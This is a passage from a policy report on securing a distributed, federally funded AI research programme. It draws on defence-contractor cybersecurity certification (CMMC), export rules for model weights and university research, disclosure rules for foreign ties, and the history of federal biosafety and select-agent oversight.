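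Far fewer companies do classified work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees about 12,500 cleared facilities belonging to about 10,000 companies. To apply for a facility clearance, a company needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it for work that requires classified information. DCSA then checks who owns and controls the company, including any foreign investors, and clears its senior managers individually. The company must also appoint a security officer and run a programme to detect insider threats. It needs separate approval to store classified documents on site.

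### Three thefts

Foreign hackers have done a lot of damage without breaking into classified networks. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman with an aviation company and an office in Canada, worked with two hackers in China from 2008 to 2014. According to US prosecutors, he told them which people and companies to target. The hackers gained access through emails that appeared to come from people the recipients knew, then sent Su lists of the files they had found. He marked the ones worth stealing and translated some of them into Chinese.

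Their main target was Boeing's C-17 military transport plane. The hackers reported to their superiors that they had copied 630,000 files, or 65 gigabytes, for about $400,000, though they may have exaggerated to impress them. They also took data on the F-22 and F-35 fighters. The FBI used search warrants to get the conspirators' emails and pieced the scheme together from them, and Canadian police arrested Su in 2014. He pleaded guilty in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. Boeing is one of the largest defense contractors, and even its big security budget did not keep the hackers out.

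In January and February 2018, Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes from a contractor working for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Rhode Island. The Washington Post reported the theft that June, citing unnamed American officials. The files covered Sea Dragon, a secret project linked to a planned supersonic anti-ship missile for submarines, along with sensor data and information on submarine radio rooms. The officials did not name the contractor or explain how the hackers got in.

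The contractor had kept all this on an unclassified network. The officials said the files together could count as classified even if no single file did. The same problem could arise with AI, because a thief could reconstruct a training method from test results, chat messages and code that each look harmless.

Small suppliers can be much easier to break into. In 2016 hackers took about 30 gigabytes of data, including information on the F-35 and the P-8 patrol aircraft, from an Australian engineering firm of about 50 people. The firm was a subcontractor four levels down from the main contracts and had one person running its computers. An official of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, later told a conference that the hackers had used a flaw in the firm's helpdesk software left unpatched for a year. Some of the firm's systems still had default passwords.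 The hackers had been inside for months when a partner organization alerted the agency.

### Years of taking contractors' word

The Pentagon relies mainly on SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to protect controlled unclassified information (CUI). The standard has 110 requirements, such as limiting each user's access to what the job needs, keeping logs, fixing known flaws and adding a second login step in case someone steals a password. Assessors check compliance against 320 more detailed objectives.

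The Pentagon has required contractors that handle CUI to meet the standard since 2016. They must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours and pass the same duties to subcontractors, according to NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* (2026), a guide for businesses in North Carolina. But for years the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors to judge their own compliance.

After the Navy theft, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked the Pentagon's inspector general to look into contractors' security. The audit, published in July 2019, found that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements. Auditors found weak passwords and logins that lacked a second verification step, which are among the cheapest problems to fix.

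Contractors have a reason to overrate themselves, since a bad score could lose them a contract. But honest self-assessment is also hard. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits the outside assessors, admitted that its own self-assessments had been less rigorous than later outside checks. It blamed a conflict of interest, because security staff who report a gap to their bosses may be reporting their own failure. The Cyber AB has an interest in outside assessment, but this admission reflected poorly on it.

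Contractors that lie also risk prosecution. The Justice Department has used the False Claims Act, which penalizes fraud against the government, to pursue alleged failures to meet cybersecurity terms. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, a law firm's commentary, notes that an inaccurate self-assessment can create liability under the act. The threat of prosecution probably deters deliberate lying more than carelessness, and prosecution comes too late to recover a stolen file.

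### Certification in three levels

In 2020 the Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check compliance before it awards a contract. Companies complained that the first version was too complex and expensive, and the Pentagon simplified it. The current version has three levels.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses the company | Companies expected |
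|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information | 15 | The company itself, every year | 139,000 |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | An outside assessor if the CUI is defence-related, otherwise the company itself, every three years | 81,000 |
| 3 | CUI for critical programmes | 134 | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years | 1,500 |

The official who needs the work done chooses the level, and a company must have reached it by the time it wins the contract. Companies at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. The 24 extra requirements at Level 3 are meant to help against advanced persistent threats, which are skilled attackers, often states, who stay in a network for a long time. The Pentagon therefore expected fewer than 2 percent of the companies that handle CUI to need defences aimed at the kind of attacker behind the Su Bin and Navy thefts.

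The Cyber AB authorizes private firms to do the outside assessments. A company hires and pays one of these firms, which could tempt assessors to be lenient. The Pentagon first checks each assessment firm against SP 800-171, and the Cyber AB enforces a code of conduct. These controls reduce the conflict of interest but don't remove it.

### Why the November phase did not begin

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, started CMMC on 10 November 2025 with self-assessments. A second phase, due on 10 November 2026, would have made outside assessment a condition of many contracts. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended that phase and set up a task force to review the whole programme. The Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) attributes the decision to costs that were driving small businesses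 away and a shortage of assessors to do the work by November.

The suspension leaves the security requirements in force. During the review, officials may ask only for self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, and the government will inspect selected companies. By late October, the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The second phase apparently did not begin on 10 November.

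About 2,000 contractors had reached Level 2 through an outside assessment by August, according to the Cyber AB. That is less than 3 percent of the roughly 77,000 that the Pentagon expected to need one. The number of authorized assessment firms had grown from 92 in December 2025 to more than 110, and the number of certified assessors from 633 to more than 1,100.

Certifying 77,000 companies every three years would take about 25,500 assessments a year. Each assessment needs at least three certified assessors, so 1,100 people could form about 370 teams. Each team would have to complete about 70 assessments a year. From early 2025 to August 2026, the industry completed roughly 1,250 a year, or one twentieth of the eventual need. The pace was slow partly because most contractors had no deadline yet, so demand was low.

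The Pentagon planned to phase in the assessments. In 2024 it expected only about 500 outside assessments in the first year, so the industry was ahead of that forecast. The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028, when the original rollout was due to finish. Part of the delay comes from background checks on new assessors, which take several months. Contractors' own staff don't need the same checks to handle CUI.

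GAO had warned about the shortage in March. Its auditors found that the Pentagon had no documented plan for what to do if private assessors couldn't meet demand. Officials told the auditors that this was outside the department's control and that senior leaders could issue waivers. GAO objected that frequent waivers would undermine the programme's purpose. Four months later, the shortage helped stop the second phase.

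### The cost to small suppliers

The Small Business Administration counted more than 120,000 affected small contractors and estimated that certification would cost a small firm nearly $593,800 with an outside assessment and about $388,600 without one, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. The Pentagon had estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type.

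The estimates probably differ so much because they measure different things. The Pentagon reasoned that companies had been obliged to meet the 110 requirements since 2016, so it did not count them as a new cost. The SBA's figure for self-assessment is far too high to cover paperwork alone, so it probably includes the security work itself. By the SBA's numbers, outside assessment accounts for only about a third of the total, so suspending it saves small firms no more than that unless they also stop protecting the information.

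Critics say this expense drives out suppliers the Pentagon needs. SBA (2026) reported that the pressure had caused many firms to leave defence work or consider leaving. Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said the rules were locking out start-ups and small manufacturers. Fewer suppliers would mean less competition and a greater risk that a whole programme stops when one company fails.

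Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that the Pentagon's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause. The responses are weak evidence of what contractors in general think, since firms with complaints are more likely to respond. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, argued that passing an assessment at one moment does not make a company secure, and pointed out that CMMC ignores the machinery on production lines.

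The Cyber AB replied that about 80 percent of the assessment firms are small businesses. They met the same 110 requirements, and unlike defence contractors they can't charge the cost back to the government. This shows that small firms can meet the requirements, but a cybersecurity company is much better placed to pass than a machine shop is. The Cyber AB acknowledged that some would-be assessors had failed.

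The Professional Services Council, a contractors' trade group, wanted the Pentagon to run the programme better without weakening its requirements. According to Secureframe (2026), a compliance software company, several groups complained that officials mark CUI inconsistently. Main contractors then apply the requirements to all their subcontractors, including some that will never handle CUI. Clearer marking is probably the easiest improvement, and it could spare these firms the cost of complying without exposing any sensitive information.

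The Cyber AB also suggested giving small firms grants or tax credits, or letting them work in a secure computing environment run by the government or a main contractor. A shared environment would move much of the burden to an organization that can afford it, but it would also put many firms' files in one place, so its operator would need much better protection than any one of those firms.

### What the standards would mean for AI performers

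RAND's 2024 report on model weights lists SP 800-171 or an equivalent among the measures for SL3, and protection like that for top-secret information among those for SL5. Meeting SP 800-171 is therefore only part of reaching SL3. The standard protects documents on ordinary networks and has no requirements specific to model weights, such as restricting the interfaces used to access them.

US rules on controlled unclassified information (CUI) don't cover most frontier models. GAO's definition excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and did not receive from the government or create on its behalf. A model that a developer trains with investors' money is therefore generally not CUI, even if its theft would be dangerous. A government that pays for the work could require protection in its contracts, as the Pentagon does.

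Nobody has published a count of AI performers that could meet either standard, but the 342 institutions in the first round of Genesis awards allow a rough guess. If they had certificates at the same rate as the defence contractors that need them, only about nine would have one. This is probably much too low, because the 16 national laboratories already work under federal security rules, and many of the large companies and research universities do defence work. Perhaps 50 to 100 of the 342 could meet SP 800-171 today on at least one system, and a majority might be able to with money and a year or two.

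The leading American frontier developers could all afford to meet SP 800-171, but Anthropic's caveat about insiders suggests that full SL3 is harder.

If frontier models required top-secret-level protection, far fewer organizations could hold a copy, perhaps five to ten, because only the nuclear weapons laboratories and the few cloud companies that run classified data centres already protect information at that level. Training a model at classified sites would be harder, because they would need enough advanced chips and cleared researchers. A top-secret clearance alone would not get an organization to SL5.

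Certification would also be expensive for small research teams. By the SBA's estimate, an outside assessment and the work it requires would use up most or all of a Phase I Genesis award, and 4 to 10 percent of a Phase II award. A programme could avoid this cost by keeping sensitive models and data on a better-protected organization's machines and giving small teams access through an interface. This arrangement suits AI research better than manufacturing, because a machine shop needs the drawing itself to make a part.

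A three-year certificate is also a poor fit for companies that constantly rebuild their computing systems. Under CMMC, a company that significantly changes a certified system needs a full reassessment, which discourages it from making improvements. The standards also change slowly. CMMC still uses the 2020 version of SP 800-171, although NIST published a new one in May 2024. The Cyber AB wants to let assessors check only what has changed and to reward companies that monitor their systems continuously. An AI programme would need similar rules from the start.

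The government could inspect an AI programme's performers directly, though the Cyber AB considers this infeasible across the whole defence industry. The Pentagon's own assessors had examined 357 organizations by October 2024, according to the cybersecurity company Coalfire Federal (2024). That is slightly more than the number of institutions in the first Genesis round. The government would still need many more inspectors to reinspect performers often enough, and few existing inspectors have experience with large AI clusters. But if it gave the model weights to only ten performers, it could keep a permanent team at each.

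## University grantees: open research, export rules and foreign researchers

Universities lead most of the first Genesis awards. Unlike weapons contractors, they publish their results and recruit students from around the world. American law mostly allows this. A university may share basic research with anyone, but it faces restrictions once the work involves controlled technology or a sponsor's limits on publication. The boundary is harder to draw for frontier AI, because a university laboratory can do ordinary, publishable research on a model that a company keeps secret.

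### Unrestricted unless classified

The policy dates from the Cold War, when officials worried that the Soviet Union was getting useful technology from American campuses. Universities worried that restrictions would do more harm than the leaks. A statement kept by the Reagan Library (1985) describes widespread concern that efforts to keep sensitive technology from adversaries could restrain scientific exchange. President Ronald Reagan responded on 21 September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189).

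The White House's 1985 directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research, industrial development and product design, because organizations ordinarily restrict those results for commercial or security reasons.

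Under NSDD-189, fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and an agency that needs to control it should classify it. Agencies may not restrict unclassified, federally funded fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", a rule quoted in UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, guidance on research contracts between universities and companies. That exception allows export controls, which are based on a statute. NSDD-189 is a presidential instruction to federal agencies, so a president could withdraw it without asking Congress.

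### Exports that never leave the country

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Sharing it on campus can count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule on deemed exports, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

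Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons, so a Chinese doctoral student on a student visa is a foreign person but a Chinese professor with a green card is not. A release also requires the student to learn something. The bureau explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item, or merely having the chance to see it, is not necessarily a release.

Most university work is exempt from these rules under the fundamental research exclusion. Section 734.8 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations exempts technology and software that arise during, or result from, fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The exemption still applies if a journal rejects the work, according to the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

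Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory, tells its staff that they lose the exclusion if a sponsor or the government must approve publication, or if they accept limits on the citizenship of team members. The exclusion also does not cover controlled equipment, research outside the United States or work with organizations on the government's blacklists, according to the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*. Most importantly for AI, it covers the results of research but not controlled technology that someone gives a laboratory to do the research, such as a company's unpublished model weights.

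The exclusion also has an awkward effect on safety. If a laboratory trains a model that it plans to publish, then decides that the weights are too dangerous to release, the exclusion no longer covers them. If it posts them online anyway, the export rules do not apply to them at all.

A laboratory that loses the exclusion needs a licence only if the technology is on the control list for the student's country, or if another rule covers the particular user or use. The list includes technology for making advanced AI chips but generally not ordinary machine-learning code.

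### Whether unpublished weights are controlled

The control list has not had an entry specifically for AI model weights since 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary. Commerce can still require a licence for a particular model by writing to the company that made it.

The list entry, 4E091, came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any destination, with exceptions for close allies. The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, except those trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best published model. Open-weight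 models needed no licence, and the rule put no new limits on using a model through an interface.

The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) exempts deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of organizations based in the United States or 18 partner countries. This would have let a frontier company keep its foreign engineers. Doctoral students are not permanent employees and are usually not regular employees either, so the rule would have been stricter for universities than for the companies that built the models.

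Nobody had to comply until 15 May 2025, and two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. This did not repeal the rule, and after a GAO decision on the announcement, the law firm Pillsbury warned that the rule was still in effect and that violations can be punished for five years. For about 18 months, a laboratory that gave a Chinese student access to closed frontier weights may therefore have been breaking the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) repealed the rule and says that the government never enforced it, so penalties for that period look very unlikely.

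The November rule also limits the advanced computing power that data centres may provide to companies based in China. It is aimed mainly at data centres overseas, and a student using a campus cluster in the United States is not a company based in China.

On 12 June 2026, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic without a list entry by sending it an "is informed" letter. Such letters take effect at once and without public rulemaking, as Lawfare explains. Anthropic then needed a licence to provide its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

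Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones on short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

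The June letter was legally weakest where it treated answering a prompt as an export. Mayer Brown points to three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau concluded that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. The department could reply that users can train a rival model on a large number of answers, a method known as distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the bureau does not treat sharing a program's machine-readable form as a deemed export, even though an expert can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

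A letter about the weights would have a stronger legal basis, because access to them is probably a release of technology, according to Harvard Law Review. A university's lawyer could argue that weights are like machine-readable code, since nobody can read a method directly from them. The January 2025 rule instead classified weights as technology and provided for deemed exports of them. No court appears to have decided the question.

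### One laboratory, three grants

Suppose a professor whose lab includes a doctoral student from China on a student visa wins three grants, none of which involves classified work or weapons.

| Grant | Does the exclusion hold? | Licence for the Chinese student |
|---|---|---|
| Publishable work on an open model | Yes | None |
| Publishable work on a company's unpublished weights | For the results, but not for the weights | None now, unless Commerce sends a new letter or another rule applies to the student or the use |
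| Work whose publication the sponsor must approve | No | Needed before the student receives any technology that is on the control list for China |

Anyone can download the model used in the open-model grant, so its weights are outside the export rules, and the student can adjust and test them and discuss them with anyone. Unpublished code and unfinished versions of the model are also outside the rules, as long as the laboratory intends to publish them. The professor should still check the rules before the student continues the work from Beijing or takes controlled equipment there.

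The law treats the three steps of the company-weights grant differently. When the company sends the file to the university, nothing is exported, because both are American. When the professor gives the student an account that can read or copy the file, that is probably a deemed export to China. For a frontier model, this step would have needed a licence under the January 2025 rule, and Commerce would probably have refused it. Today it generally doesn't need a licence. When the team publishes its findings, the exclusion covers them, even if the company first reads the paper to check that it doesn't reveal the company's confidential information.

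If the team adjusts the company's weights and the company keeps the new version secret, that version is also outside the exclusion. The professor could avoid most of these problems by having the student work through an interface that never shows the weights. Until June 2026, such access was clearly not an export under the bureau's published view, and it probably isn't one now that the June controls have been withdrawn.

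The company might instead ask the professor to keep Chinese citizens off the project, but by Berkeley Lab's test, a citizenship limit ends the fundamental research exclusion for the project's results. The university would then have to check the results against the control list for every other foreign member of the team, and it might also break anti-discrimination laws.

A grant that requires the sponsor's approval to publish loses the fundamental research exclusion as soon as the university accepts that condition, even if the sponsor later approves every paper. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021) interprets NSDD-189 the same way. Once the exclusion is lost, the team's unpublished results are subject to the export rules. Whether a foreign student needs a licence depends on the subject. A new way to test chatbots probably needs none, while a method for designing advanced AI chips probably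 does. If a licence is needed, the university must get it before the student reads the code or attends the technical meetings.

A small change in wording could keep this grant within the exclusion. The exclusion normally holds if the sponsor can review papers for its own confidential information or possible patents but can't veto them. University contract offices spend a lot of time negotiating this. A government sponsor may not agree to the change. If that sponsor is the Pentagon and it marks the information as controlled, the university also comes under the contractor certification rules.

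Commerce's list therefore does little to keep the company's weights from spreading. The company relies mainly on its contract with the university, backed by trade-secret law, to protect them. A government could add security conditions to its grants, but conditions on citizenship or publication would turn open research into restricted research.

### What universities must disclose

Another set of rules deals with hidden ties to foreign governments. In January 2021, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which directed agencies to make grant applicants disclose their jobs, funding and other support, including from abroad. A professor with a second salary from a Chinese university has to report it, and an agency can cut off funding to a researcher who doesn't.

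NSPM-33 also requires institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding to run a research security programme. Guidelines that the White House science office published in July 2024 require the programme to cover cybersecurity, foreign travel, security training and export-control training. Each agency then has to write these duties into its own grant terms.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 wrote some of this into law. It bars people from federal research grants if they take part in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Such programs pay researchers in return for something improper, such as handing over intellectual property or hiding the arrangement. The act also requires security training for researchers on federal grants. Universities with National Science Foundation money must report each year any gifts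 and contracts worth $50,000 or more from the four countries.

Agencies have been putting these duties into effect. Since October 2025 the foundation has required senior members of a proposed project to certify that they took security training in the previous 12 months. The House of Representatives included a much stricter measure, the SAFE Research Act, in its version of the 2026 defence bill. The act would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently worked with institutions tied to China's military, among others, but negotiators left it out of the final law in December 2025.

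Under a 2020 proclamation, the government also denies visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military modernization. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields, but in August Trump said he would welcome 600,000 students from China. A laboratory planning a five-year doctoral project can't easily predict which policy will apply when the project ends.

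The disclosure rules apply mainly to senior researchers. The doctoral student in the example would probably not have to file anything with the foundation, although students often do most of the hands-on work with a model. The rules also don't require universities to protect model weights to any particular standard. They are better suited to finding a professor's undisclosed job than to preventing someone from copying the weights.

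### Research that went abroad

The clearest prosecution under deemed-export law is that of John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee who was working on an Air Force project to control drones with plasma. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian doctoral student access to restricted technical data and took some of it on a trip to China. The university's export officer had warned him. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The contract restricted the work because of its military use, so the fundamental-research exclusion never applied. Such rules can work when the restriction is explicit and someone in the university enforces it.

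Between 2006 and 2009, Ruopeng Liu was a doctoral student in David Smith's laboratory at Duke University, which was developing materials that bend microwaves around an object. Smith later accused him of letting Chinese colleagues copy the laboratory's equipment and of passing on its ideas. Liu returned to China and founded a successful technology company in the field. He denied wrongdoing, and although the FBI investigated, prosecutors never charged him. The work was fundamental research that Duke intended to publish. If Smith's account is right, China gained years of know-how without anyone clearly breaking the law, which is the main drawback of NSDD-189.

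Other cases concern lies about money. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, hid his participation in a Chinese talent programme whose contract promised him up to $50,000 a month. A jury convicted him in 2021 of false statements and tax offences, but prosecutors did not accuse him of transferring secrets. Disclosure rules can catch this kind of concealment, which breaches a funding agency's trust but is weak evidence that research was stolen.

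A 2024 House committee report, *CCP on the Quad*, found about 8,800 papers that Pentagon-funded researchers had written with co-authors in China, more than 2,000 of them with people linked to China's defence research. The finding is worrying, but the count is a poor measure of how much secret information leaked, because anyone in China could read the published papers. Still, co-authors learn about methods, failed experiments and future plans that never appear in a paper, and for AI these are often more useful than the paper itself.

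The National Science Foundation asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, to study foreign influence on research. JASON's 2019 report, *Fundamental Research Security*, accepted that some foreign influence was improper but found its scale poorly defined. It recommended treating undisclosed ties as breaches of research integrity, supported NSDD-189, and advised against a category of unclassified but controlled research. JASON's 2024 report, *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise*, favoured judging the risks of individual projects over restricting whole fields, since sensitive topics in a field change quickly.

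Both JASON reports predate the strongest current models and concern a foundation that mostly funds publishable research. Their argument against controlling whole fields still applies to AI, but it is much less persuasive for a university that holds a company's frontier weights, which nobody meant to publish.

### The cost of driving researchers away

The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022 to fight economic espionage, but *MIT Technology Review* found in 2021 that only 19 of its 77 known cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Several cases against academics failed. Prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee.

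Administrative action probably affected more academics than the trials did. By 2023 the National Institutes of Health had asked universities about 246 scientists with suspected undisclosed foreign ties, mostly to China, and 103 had lost their jobs, according to *Science*. Some had broken disclosure rules. But a scientist who loses a job this way has fewer protections than a defendant in court, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the penalty fitted the offence.

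Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 faculty members of Chinese descent in the United States for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 percent now wanted to avoid applying for them. Frightened people may have been more likely to respond, and some who had thought about leaving may stay. Even half these rates would be a serious problem for a programme that relies on universities to apply for federal money.

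AI depends on foreign researchers more than most fields do. The think tank MacroPolo studied the backgrounds of researchers with papers at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top fifth of researchers working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Many of those who studied abroad have since become permanent residents or citizens, so export law does not treat them as foreign persons. A rule based on where people grew up would therefore exclude far more researchers than one based on the law's definition.

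Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. A supporter of tighter rules would point to the other 13. One person with the right know-how can do a lot of damage, as Klaus Fuchs did by passing atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, and a researcher who moves home legally takes the same knowledge as one who steals it.

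However, keeping Chinese students out would not necessarily keep China from catching up. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied the researchers who wrote papers for DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, which supports the concern that American universities train competitors. But more than half had never studied or worked outside China, which suggests that China can now train many of its own researchers. The United States would therefore probably lose more talent by excluding Chinese students than it would deny to China.

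This evidence supports tight control over a few projects and very little over the rest. A university doesn't need frontier weights for most of what it could contribute to a distributed programme, such as testing models, building scientific tools or inventing methods that everyone can use. The main exception is research on a model's internal workings. A laboratory can have its whole team study an open model instead, but what it learns may not hold for the stronger models that companies don't release.

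## Biosafety oversight across many federally funded laboratories

Laboratories that study dangerous germs have worked under federal oversight for about 50 years, the longest American record of supervising risky research spread over many grantees. The oversight is meant to ensure biosafety, which means preventing accidental infections and releases, and biosecurity, which means preventing theft and misuse. No single law covers both. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) describes a mixture of law, grant conditions and self-governance, much of which the government adopted in response to particular events. Most of it does not apply to privately funded research.

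### Who watches whom

The oldest layer of oversight is local. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines for genetic engineering. The guidelines require any institution that takes NIH money for such work to have an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews the experiments and decides what containment they need. The committee must have at least five members, including at least two with no other tie to the institution. The rest are usually colleagues of the scientists whose projects they review.

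The institution registers its committee with NIH, sends an update every year and reports serious accidents and violations within 30 days, according to NIH (2026). It must report some exposures immediately. NIH depends heavily on these reports, but in 2004 the Sunshine Project, a watchdog group, asked hundreds of committees for their minutes and found that some had rarely or never met.

The Federal Select Agent Program is much stricter. Run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Agriculture Department, it covers a list of especially dangerous germs and toxins, such as those that cause anthrax and Ebola. With narrow exceptions, anyone who holds one must register, regardless of who funds the work. Applicants must list their rooms, agents, planned work and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate, which the organization must normally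 renew every three years. The FBI checks the records of everyone with access, also every three years. A laboratory needs permission before it sends an agent elsewhere, and it must immediately report any theft, loss or release.

Funding agencies also review research that could be misused or could make a germ more dangerous. This layer of oversight has changed the most since 2024.

| Layer | Who judges the work | Who must comply | Main penalty |
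|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety committees | The institution's own committee | Institutions with NIH money for genetic research | Loss of NIH funding |
| Select Agent Program | Federal inspectors, with FBI checks on people | Anyone who holds a listed agent | Fines, loss of registration, prosecution |
| Funders' review | The researcher, the institution and the funder | Recipients of federal life-science money | Loss of federal funding |

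### Twenty years of registration and inspection

The programme took its present form in 2003 but did not publish an annual report until June 2016, when CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016) announced the figures for 2015. The number of registered organizations has mostly fallen since then.

| End of year | Registered organizations |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 291 |
| 2019 | 247 |
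| 2023 | 226 |
| 2024 | 230 |

Between 2015 and 2024, 105 organizations withdrew. Each had to prove that it had destroyed its stocks or passed them to another registered laboratory. Approved transfers between laboratories fell from 463 in 2015 to 231 in 2024.

The latest annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program covers 2024. Inspectors made 196 visits that year, almost one for every registered organization. The programme granted 4,210 approvals, and the FBI's checks excluded 18 people. At the end of the year, 8,902 people had approved access. The programme suspended no registrations and referred one organization for a possible fine.

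Laboratories reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases in 2024. A "release" is usually a small accident, such as a spill, a needle injury or a bite, that may have exposed a worker. None of the releases made anyone ill. Eight of the nine losses were due to record-keeping problems, and the laboratory found the missing material in the ninth.

Registered laboratories accounted for only 83 of the releases. Hospitals, diagnostic laboratories and others outside the programme reported the other 190, most of which happened when someone handled a patient's sample without knowing what was in it. Of the 945 people who received medical attention, 876 worked at these unregistered laboratories. The programme therefore seems to work fairly well for people who know they are handling something dangerous, but much of the remaining exposure is among people who don't know.

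The programme reports no deaths among workers in regulated laboratories since 2003, and no illness among the public from their work. This record does not include a University of Chicago scientist who died in 2009 after an infection with a weakened strain of plague bacteria. The rules exempted that strain because it was supposed to be harmless.

### Three failures

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and concluded that Bruce Ivins, the scientist in charge of the flask, had sent them. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence was consistent with the FBI's account but could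 not prove by itself that the spores came from that flask.

If the FBI was right that Ivins sent the anthrax letters, nearly every layer of oversight failed. Congress had ordered controls after a microbiologist obtained plague bacteria by mail under false pretences in 1995, but they covered shipments between laboratories, not scientists who already had the material. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts, working under a court order, later concluded that Ivins's psychiatric history should have kept him away from anthrax and that the Army had missed it. Ivins also helped the FBI analyse the letters.

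Congress responded in 2002 with the law behind today's registration and FBI checks. Ivins would probably have passed the FBI check, because it covers things like convictions and illegal drug use. Since 2012 the programme has also required laboratories with the most dangerous agents to assess each person's suitability and keep watching for problems. About half of the registered organizations held these agents in 2024.

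The failures of 2014 happened at CDC itself, one of the two regulators. In June, workers in its bioterrorism laboratory sent anthrax samples to less protected laboratories, believing the bacteria were dead. About 80 employees may have been exposed, though none became ill. CDC acknowledged in its own report that the same laboratory had made a similar mistake in 2006. The inquiry then uncovered a second case, in which a CDC influenza laboratory had sent the Agriculture Department a sample contaminated with a dangerous bird flu virus. Agriculture Department scientists told the CDC laboratory about the contamination in May, but CDC's leaders did not hear about it until July. That same month, workers clearing a storage room on the NIH campus found vials of smallpox that had been forgotten for decades. CDC's director closed the two CDC laboratories and stopped shipments from all of the agency's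 high-containment laboratories.

In May 2015 a Maryland company discovered live anthrax in a sample that the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had sold as dead. Over more than ten years, Dugway had mistakenly sent live spores, directly or through other laboratories, to nearly 200 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. Again, nobody fell ill. An Army investigation blamed complacency and poor leadership. Dugway was a registered site, and inspectors had visited it during those years without stopping the shipments.

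People discovered these failures after somebody died, by chance, or when a recipient tested a shipment. Routine inspection uncovered none of them. The Manhattan Project's security officers had a similarly poor record of catching spies through routine checks.

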